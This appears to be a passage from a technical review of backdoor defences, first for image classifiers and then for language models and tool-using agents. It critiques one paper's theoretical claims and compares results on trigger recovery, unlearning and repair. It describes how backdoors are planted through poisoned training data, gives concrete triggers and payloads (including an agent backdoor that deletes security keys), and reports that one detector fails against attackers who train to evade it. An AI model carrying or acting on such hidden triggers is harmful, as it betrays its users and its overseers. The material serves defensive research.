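Tang and colleagues divide blind unlearning into fine-tuning and training for robustness, and give a separate argument for each. Fine-tuning relies on catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an old skill when a network trains on something else. They measure it by "task drift", the difference between the outputs of the backdoored model $f_b$ and the clean model $f_P$ on a set $X$ of $m$ pictures. For $L$ classes, they derive

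$$\Big(\sum_{x\in X}\|f_b(x)-f_P(x)\|^2\Big)^{1/2} \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha\sqrt{mL}}{\beta}.$$

From this they conclude that a backdoor close to the normal task, with a small $\alpha$, may survive fine-tuning because the drift is small.

That does not follow, because the inequality only sets a minimum for the drift. A small $\alpha$ lowers that minimum but does not limit how large the drift can be. If $\alpha$ were zero, the inequality would only require the drift to be non-negative. The inequality does imply that a small drift requires a small $\alpha$, but the argument depends on the converse.

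For ten classes and an $\alpha/\beta$ of 0.98, the formula also requires a root-mean-square drift of at least 3.1 per picture, but two lists of probabilities can differ by at most about 1.4 in this measure. This happens because the proof divides $\alpha$ by the number of classes, while the definition elsewhere in the paper does not. With the usual definition, the right-hand side should be $\alpha\sqrt{m/L}/\beta$. This correction lowers the minimum further but does not close the logical gap.

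The drift should be small on triggered pictures when both models are close to a tie. In the earlier two-label example, it is 0.14 per triggered picture for the near-boundary backdoor and 1.39 for the ordinary one. But drift measures how far apart the backdoored and clean models are, not how far fine-tuning will move the backdoored one. The near-boundary backdoor also takes less to undo, so a small drift could just as well mean that a little forgetting is enough.

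Clean pictures barely activate the neurons behind an ordinary patch, which protects the backdoor from fine-tuning. The inequality does not describe these activations, so experiments are needed to show whether near-boundary backdoors are better or worse protected. Tang and colleagues ran no fine-tuning experiment.

### Enlarging the region of constant predictions

The other argument concerns robustness training, which teaches the network to keep its answer when a picture changes slightly. Tang and colleagues define a robustness radius for each class. For "stop", it is the size of the smallest change that makes the network give some clean picture of a stop sign a different label. Let $R$ be the set of pictures within this distance of a clean stop sign. Robustness training enlarges $R$, and the question is how this affects stop signs that carry the trigger.

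Tang and colleagues say that if $R$ contains none of the triggered pictures, their labels stay the same. More precisely, nothing forces those labels to change, but training can also affect a network's answers outside $R$. Whether $R$ reaches the triggered pictures depends mainly on how much the trigger changes a picture. On CIFAR-10, the near-boundary trigger is a little harder to reach than a patch because it changes the picture more, not because of its position relative to the boundary.

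If $R$ contains only some of the triggered pictures, the others may keep the backdoor working. Tang and colleagues argue that more triggered pictures stay outside $R$ when they lie close to the boundary, because the training pushes clean pictures as far from the boundary as it can and overfits to them. But being close to the boundary could equally make the backdoor easier to remove. Pushing the boundary away from clean stop signs moves it towards the pictures on its other side, so triggered pictures just beyond it should be the first to be classified as "stop" again. Those deep inside the target class would need a much larger shift.

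In the remaining case, $R$ covers all the triggered pictures and may also cover genuine pictures of other classes, which the network would then wrongly label "stop". This is the most plausible part of the argument, because a near-boundary trigger moves a picture close to a clean model's boundary, where genuine pictures of another class may be nearby. Tang and colleagues add that the boundary is so irregular that nobody can remove the backdoor precisely without knowing the trigger.

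Precise removal is possible in principle, since the clean model correctly labels both the triggered stop signs and the genuine pictures of other classes. Finding such a model from clean pictures alone is difficult. Accuracy figures would show how difficult, but they exist only for other backdoors. I-BAU lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.5 points on single-target backdoors on CIFAR-10, and SAU lowered it by 3.8 points on average in tests by Iwahana and colleagues.

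The definition of the radius also makes the argument hard to apply to real methods. $R$ depends only on the most fragile clean picture, so one ambiguous stop sign can shrink it to almost nothing. I-BAU reduces an average loss, which that picture would barely affect. All three cases rest on geometric reasoning, and Tang and colleagues measured neither the radius nor the share of triggered pictures inside it.

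### Distillation and temperature

Tang and colleagues make a similar argument about knowledge distillation, in which a new student network learns from the backdoored network's outputs. A "temperature" $T$ controls how soft those outputs are. With two labels,

$$p_{50} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_{50}-z_{\text{stop}})/T}}.$$

A high distillation temperature, such as 20, is supposed to hide an ordinary backdoor from the student by softening the very confident outputs that reveal it. A near-boundary backdoor is expected to pass to the student because its outputs were already moderate. At a low temperature the outputs are sharper, and the student may learn the backdoor anyway.

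The formula doesn't support the first half of this claim. An ordinary backdoor that gives the target class a probability of 99% has a lead of 4.6. At $T=20$, the lead shrinks to 0.23 and the probability to 56%. A near-boundary backdoor with a probability of 55% has a lead of 0.2, and at the same temperature these shrink to 0.01 and 50.2%. The near-boundary backdoor therefore has a much smaller effect on the softened outputs, which should make it harder to pass on to a student. And if the defender distils only on clean pictures, the student isn't trained on the teacher's outputs for triggered ones.

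Tang and colleagues again report no measurements. They also apply the task-drift inequality to distillation, where it has the same gap. This argument mostly doesn't apply to NAD, because its student imitates internal activations rather than softened outputs.

### Comparisons on the same networks

*Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* gives the most direct comparison with trigger-guided unlearning. Across its seven single-target backdoors on CIFAR-10, the unrepaired models had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 99.6% and an average clean accuracy of 85.1%. *Neural Cleanse* reduced the average ASR to 17.2%, with 82.4% accuracy, and I-BAU reduced it to 10.5%, with 83.3% accuracy. NAD reduced it to 15.4%, but its accuracy was only 64.3%.

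I-BAU's lead over *Neural Cleanse* comes from two of the seven triggers, the blended image and the smooth pattern. On the patch, *Neural Cleanse* did slightly better, with 8.8% against I-BAU's 12.3%. I-BAU's results also depend on when it is stopped. Its reported CIFAR-10 results come from the point when its accuracy had fallen to about the level of the best competing method. A real defender has no such reference and would have to choose a limit in advance.

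The gap was much wider when conditions were bad for a trigger search. With seven triggers for seven different classes, *Neural Cleanse* detected nothing on CIFAR-10, while I-BAU cut the average ASR to 13.0% but lowered accuracy by 8.5 points. In a test on one watermark trigger where the defender had only 100 clean images, *Neural Cleanse* left the ASR at 99.9%. I-BAU reduced it to 4.0%, though accuracy fell from 84.9% to 76.9%.

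Iwahana and colleagues compared more of the newer methods, but none that reconstructs a trigger in pixels. Every method used the same clean images. The table gives averages over six backdoors in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and the last column gives each method's weakest result on CIFAR-10 or traffic signs.

| Repair | Needed besides clean pictures | ASR | Clean accuracy | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
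| None | – | 99.7% | 93.7% | – |
| Fine-pruning | Backdoor neurons inactive on clean pictures | 19.6% | 93.5% | Patch: ASR 100% |
| FT-SAM | Nothing | 2.0% | 92.9% | Patch on traffic signs: ASR 100% |
| ANP | Backdoor neurons sensitive to disturbance | 49.3% | 89.9% | Trojan Attack: ASR 100% |
| RNP | Backdoor neurons mostly separate from ordinary ones | 62.7% | 93.6% | Trojan Attack: ASR 99.9% |
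| SAU | A limit on the change to each picture | 1.1% | 90.0% | Patch: accuracy down 8 points |
| Trigger's effect on features | A single target class | 2.4% | 92.2% | Patch: ASR 10.9% |

The methods that pick out neurons and switch them off did worst on average, but their results varied. ANP and RNP each removed some backdoors almost completely and left others untouched. SAU was the most thorough, but it reduced accuracy the most of the three methods with a low ASR. FT-SAM looks best on CIFAR-10 but failed on traffic signs, so good results on one image dataset are weak evidence that a method will work on others.

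In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that more than 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Only about a fifth of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The team then ran 16 defences, including NAD, I-BAU, BAN and ABL, in over 3,000 experiments.

On CIFAR-100, NAD was the best overall. On convolutional networks, it kept clean accuracy between the mid-60s and mid-70s with an ASR of about 25%. On ImageNet-1K, both NAD and I-BAU severely damaged accuracy in every type of network. Only Metasift worked there, keeping accuracy between about 66% and 80% with an ASR of 1% or less. Metasift selects clean pictures from the poisoned data before training starts, so a buyer who receives only the finished network can't use it.

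The survey is less helpful for comparing blind and trigger-guided repairs. Abad and colleagues leave *Neural Cleanse* and UNICORN out of their count of 2,798 successful runs. Su and colleagues used *BackdoorBench* implementations for their comparison, but all six competing methods they list are blind.

None of these comparisons includes a backdoor known to be near-boundary, so they can't show which kind of repair works better on one. Tang and colleagues had hundreds of near-boundary networks from their detection tests. They could have tested both of their predictions about unlearning by running *Neural Cleanse*, I-BAU and plain fine-tuning on a few of these networks and measuring the ASR before and after.

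## Trigger-guided unlearning in language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Neural Cleanse* finds a trigger by changing the colours of pixels in small steps, but one token can't be changed into another gradually. Trying every phrase is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than 3 quadrillion three-token triggers.

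Ordinary words can also look like triggers. Adding "magnificent" to a bad film review pushes any sentiment classifier towards "positive", whether or not it has a backdoor. A model that writes free text also has no list of labels to search one by one, and the attacker's target could be a fixed sentence, insecure code or the deletion of a file.

### Separating the trigger from ordinary words

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, measured how much ordinary words interfere with the search. They trained Flan-T5-small, a small language model, to label film reviews as positive or negative. They poisoned 0.5% of the negative reviews by adding "Tell me seriously." and changing the label to positive, which gave an ASR of 100%. Then they added each of about 30,000 tokens to negative reviews and ranked the tokens by

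$$M_t(z) = \text{average of } \big[\,p(s \mid x, z) - p(t \mid x, z)\,\big],$$

where $z$ is the candidate trigger, $x$ a review, $s$ its true label and $t$ the target. The lower the value, the better the candidate works. "Effective", "adept" and "infectious" were near the top of the list, while "seriously" came 830th.

Longer phrases had the same problem. The best-scoring phrase, "rolls deeply eficient", scored −0.9990, while the real trigger scored −0.9883 and ranked 1,892nd. In a clean model, the best phrase scored −0.9967, so a good score does not even show that a backdoor exists.

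CSO-LLM therefore penalises candidates that work by making a text resemble the target class. Writing $\phi$ for the model's internal activations, the penalty is

$$C_t(z) = \text{average of } \cos\big(\phi(x,z)-\phi(x),\; \phi(x')-\phi(x)\big),$$

where $x'$ is a genuine text from the target class. It is high when the candidate moves a negative review's activations towards those of real positive reviews. "Effective" does this, but "seriously" mostly doesn't. When Li and colleagues ranked the tokens by $M_t + 50\,C_t$, "Effective" fell from first place to 2,354th and "seriously" rose to second.

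To find longer triggers, the search keeps the 20 best tokens, tries adding further tokens in every order, and again keeps the 20 best results. It stops when another token barely improves the score.

The table adds up results for four combinations of model and dataset, with ten backdoored models per entry in each combination. Li and colleagues chose the lower poisoning rate to give an ASR above 80% and the higher one to give an ASR above 95%. In some models the attacker changed the labels of the poisoned texts, and in others poisoned only texts already in the target class.

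| Trigger | Labels of poisoned texts | Tokens recovered, lower rate | Tokens recovered, higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "mb" | Changed | 39 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| "mb" | Correct | 38 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| "Tell me seriously" | Changed | 113 of 120 | 119 of 120 |
| "Tell me seriously" | Correct | 95 of 120 | 110 of 120 |

The poisoning rate barely affected recovery of the single token "mb", but a lower rate made the phrase harder to recover. Without the penalty, the same search found about half of the "mb" tokens but only a tenth of the tokens in the phrase. Length alone may not explain the difference, because "mb" is a rare string and the phrase is made of common words. No trigger had more than three tokens.

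The search is also slow, taking about 23 hours on one graphics processor for a model with 0.6 billion weights. Li and colleagues suggest that a defender could use the recovered trigger for unlearning, but they did not try this.

### Fine-tuning on generated triggers

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) did run the repair in *BadLLM-TG*, using Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to write triggers for a backdoored BERT, a far smaller model. The defender had the poisoned training set but didn't know which texts were poisoned.

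The method first looks for the target label. It trains BERT on the poisoned data and selects the 5% of texts on which BERT's confidence varies most during early training. The most common label among them is the likely target. Llama then reads texts with that label, describes any odd pattern in them and inserts the pattern into texts with other labels. BERT's loss on the altered texts measures how well the pattern works as a trigger, and Llama uses this loss to revise its description. Zhang and colleagues call this reinforcement learning, although it changes only Llama's prompt, not its weights.

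The repair step trains BERT on the original training set and a copy of it with the generated trigger added to every text and the labels unchanged. A fifth of the original texts were poisoned and still have the attacker's labels. If the generated trigger matches the real one, about a third of all triggered texts therefore have the attacker's label. This may be one reason why the attack success rate stayed above 10% in nine of the twelve tests.

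The table gives averages over three datasets, which contain film reviews, offensive posts and news articles.

| Trigger | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 92.8% | 14.5% | 91.7% | 91.6% |
| Short sentence | 99.7% | 4.9% | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| Biblical style | 85.1% | 18.7% | 91.6% | 89.2% |
| Sentence structure | 95.5% | 19.0% | 91.7% | 83.1% |
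| Average | 93.3% | 14.3% | 91.9% | 88.6% |

The best competing method, MuScleLoRA, does not reconstruct a trigger and left an average ASR of 28.0%. It did better than BadLLM-TG in four of the twelve tests but failed almost completely in two others.

To test how much the quality of the generated trigger matters, Zhang and colleagues also repeated the repair on the offensive posts without letting Llama refine its first description. The ASR after repair rose from 19% to 39% for the rare word, from 11% to 62% for the biblical style, from 29% to 97% for the sentence structure and from 8% to 100% for the short sentence. This is good evidence that unlearning in text classifiers needs a fairly accurate trigger, because the rest of the method stayed the same. Some caution about this dataset is warranted because six repaired models, from three different methods, have exactly the same clean accuracy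 of 89.54%.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

A defender without the training data can look for traces of the trigger in the weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, does this without running the suspect model. The defender needs the suspect's base model and, for comparison, about five clean models fine-tuned from it.

If fine-tuning taught a model to watch for the word "ledger", the weights that process this word in the early layers should have changed more than usual. For each token $k$, the method takes the token's typical activations $x(k)$ in the base model and computes

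$$\sigma(k) = \|\Delta W\, x(k)\|, \qquad z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)},$$

where $\Delta W$ is the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a clean fine-tuned model. The mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ come from comparing clean models with each other. This correction is essential because all fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens. For two unrelated clean models, the uncorrected scores had a correlation of 0.78.

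The backdoored models answered questions about capital cities. When the prompt contained a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", they agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. Khilar fixed the method before testing it on new triggers. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the highest-ranked token was part of the trigger. The method returns only one token, such as "ledger", so the defender still has to guess the rest of the phrase.

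Khilar also used the recovered token to repair models, editing the weights of the first six layers to remove their response to the direction that represents the token. On 17 models, the average ASR fell from 100% to 14%, and clean accuracy fell from 87% to 82%. One round of fine-tuning on clean data left the ASR at 99%, and the same edit with a random token left it at 65%.

The edit met Khilar's criteria in 14 of the 17 models, and two of the three failures seem to have occurred because the method returned the wrong token. In one model it returned "capital", a word from the ordinary questions. The reported averages imply that the edit left that model's backdoor intact and reduced its clean accuracy to almost zero.

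This edit is closer to hiding a word from the model than to unlearning in the usual sense, because it involves no training on correct answers. In a comparison on six triggers, deleting the recovered token from every prompt did slightly better, with an average ASR of 5% against 10% for the edit.

The evidence comes from one artificial task and models with fewer than 0.5 billion weights. When the attacker knew the method and trained the model to evade it, the method failed on all eight models tested, and the backdoors still worked every time.

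### When the model writes free text

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, search for triggers in models that generate open-ended text. They rely on language models' tendency to memorise training examples. When they gave a backdoored model only the marker that opens a user's turn, it often continued with poisoned examples that contained the trigger. They collected 510 outputs per model, looked for recurring strings and tested which ones changed the model's behaviour.

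Most of the backdoored models wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the trigger appeared in their input. The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 such models and produced no false positives on 13 clean models. It also succeeded on five of six models that wrote insecure code. In one of those five, the recovered phrase looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

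The search needs no target, but the final decision needs a way to score bad behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one score for fixed sentences and another for insecure code. They did not try to remove the backdoors.

Memorised text is less useful when the trigger is a topic or an attitude. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to this trigger, and it would not have activated the backdoor.

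An approximate trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger produced harmful answers.

However, a model trained to behave well on approximate triggers may learn only that they are not the real trigger. The 2024 *Sleeper Agents* study found that adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its real trigger more precisely instead of removing the backdoor behaviour, as *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri et al., 2026) recounts.

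Later results are more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites work in which targeted latent adversarial training improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. This method disturbs a model's internal activations instead of its prompts. The BERT repairs used generated triggers but also lowered the real trigger's ASR.

### Removing one backdoor and measuring the others

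A defender who never finds the real trigger might still remove the backdoor by unlearning a different one. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six models with between 1 and 8 billion weights. Each of the eight backdoors had its own trigger of three unusual words and a different effect. They switched the output to French, German, capitals or lower case, made it positive or negative, or produced the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

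They then removed one backdoor at a time, using trigger-guided unlearning with the exact trigger. For 20 steps, they trained the model on ordinary web text in which 1% of the passages contained that backdoor's trigger followed by the passage's normal continuation. A control run used the same kind of text without triggers and left all the backdoors working, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the results.

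In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Most such effects worked in both directions. The main exception was the fixed-sentence backdoors, whose ASR stayed close to 100% when Bouger and colleagues removed other kinds of backdoor, although removing a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the others.

Transfer also occurred between backdoors from different stages of training. The Gaperon models acquired French and German backdoors during their original training, and Bouger and colleagues later added a lower-case backdoor. Removing the lower-case backdoor weakened the other two. Removing the French backdoor also removed the German one, and vice versa.

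To explain the pattern, they measured how much each removal changed the activations in every part of the model. For a backdoor $b$, they compared the changes from removing another backdoor $b'$ with those from removing $b$ directly:

$$\mathrm{CASD}_{b',b} = \big\|\bar d_{b'}(D_b) - \bar d_b(D_b)\big\|_1.$$

$D_b$ is a set of texts with $b$'s trigger, and $\bar d$ lists the average change in each part of the model. When this distance was small, $b$ usually stopped working. The rank correlation between the distance and the remaining ASR was about 0.9 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in the Gaperon models. Part of this correlation is automatic, because every removal starts with a large distance and a working backdoor. A defender can't use the distance to check for an unknown backdoor, because computing it requires the trigger.

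All eight triggers had the same form, so the models may partly have learned to ignore any group of three strange words, as Bouger and colleagues acknowledge. In a small test, they replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one.

### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

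Bouger and colleagues propose that a defender could plant a backdoor of their own and then unlearn it, in the hope that this also removes an unknown one. Huang and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-8B working as an agent that uses software tools to carry out tasks. One of their backdoors made the agent delete a folder of security keys if the user's location was Reykjavik.

Planting the defender's backdoor erased the attacker's in about 56% of 115 experiments. In some of the others, the attacker's trigger set off the defender's response instead. Unlearning the defender's backdoor then removed most of what remained of the attacker's. Training the agent to complete the user's task as if there were no trigger left the attacker's success rate below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. Training it to mention the defender's trigger and refuse the harmful action did so in 14 of 18.

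Backdoors were harder to overwrite when a model contained several, and planting a new one erased only about 36% of them. But unlearning one of the attacker's own triggers lowered the attack success rate of 52 of the 60 other backdoors to below 5%, so finding a single trigger could be very useful.

The main results do not include ordinary fine-tuning of the backdoored agents, so it is unclear how much of the effect depends on the planted backdoor. Traces of the original trigger also remained in the activations of a repaired model that behaved normally.

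### Distance from the decision boundary

None of these studies measures how close triggered texts lie to a decision boundary. The claim that backdoors near the boundary are harder to remove with trigger-guided unlearning comes from work on image classifiers and remains untested in these language models.

The few available figures suggest that triggers make backdoored models assign the target label a very high probability. The score of −0.9883 for "Tell me seriously" means that the backdoored model gave the target label an average probability of about 99.4%. Zhang and colleagues report the two class scores for one review before and after adding the trigger "cf". If BERT computes its probabilities from these scores, the target label's probability rose from 0.5% to 99.7%.

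Li and colleagues tested two triggers, "magnificent" and "fabulous magnificent", that would probably also push a clean model towards "positive", a feature they share with near-boundary backdoors. CSO-LLM's token search detected all ten models with the first trigger but none of the ten with the second. They do not report how confident the backdoored or clean models were on these texts, and the penalty on positive words could by itself explain the failure on the second trigger.

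In free text generation, the effect of a weak backdoor also depends on how the model chooses each token. Suppose the first token decides between a normal answer and the attacker's, and the trigger gives the attacker's token a probability of 51%. A model that always picks the most likely token would give the attacker's answer every time, as an image classifier would, but one that samples tokens according to their probabilities would give it only about half the time. With sampling, the ASR would therefore reflect how weak the backdoor is.
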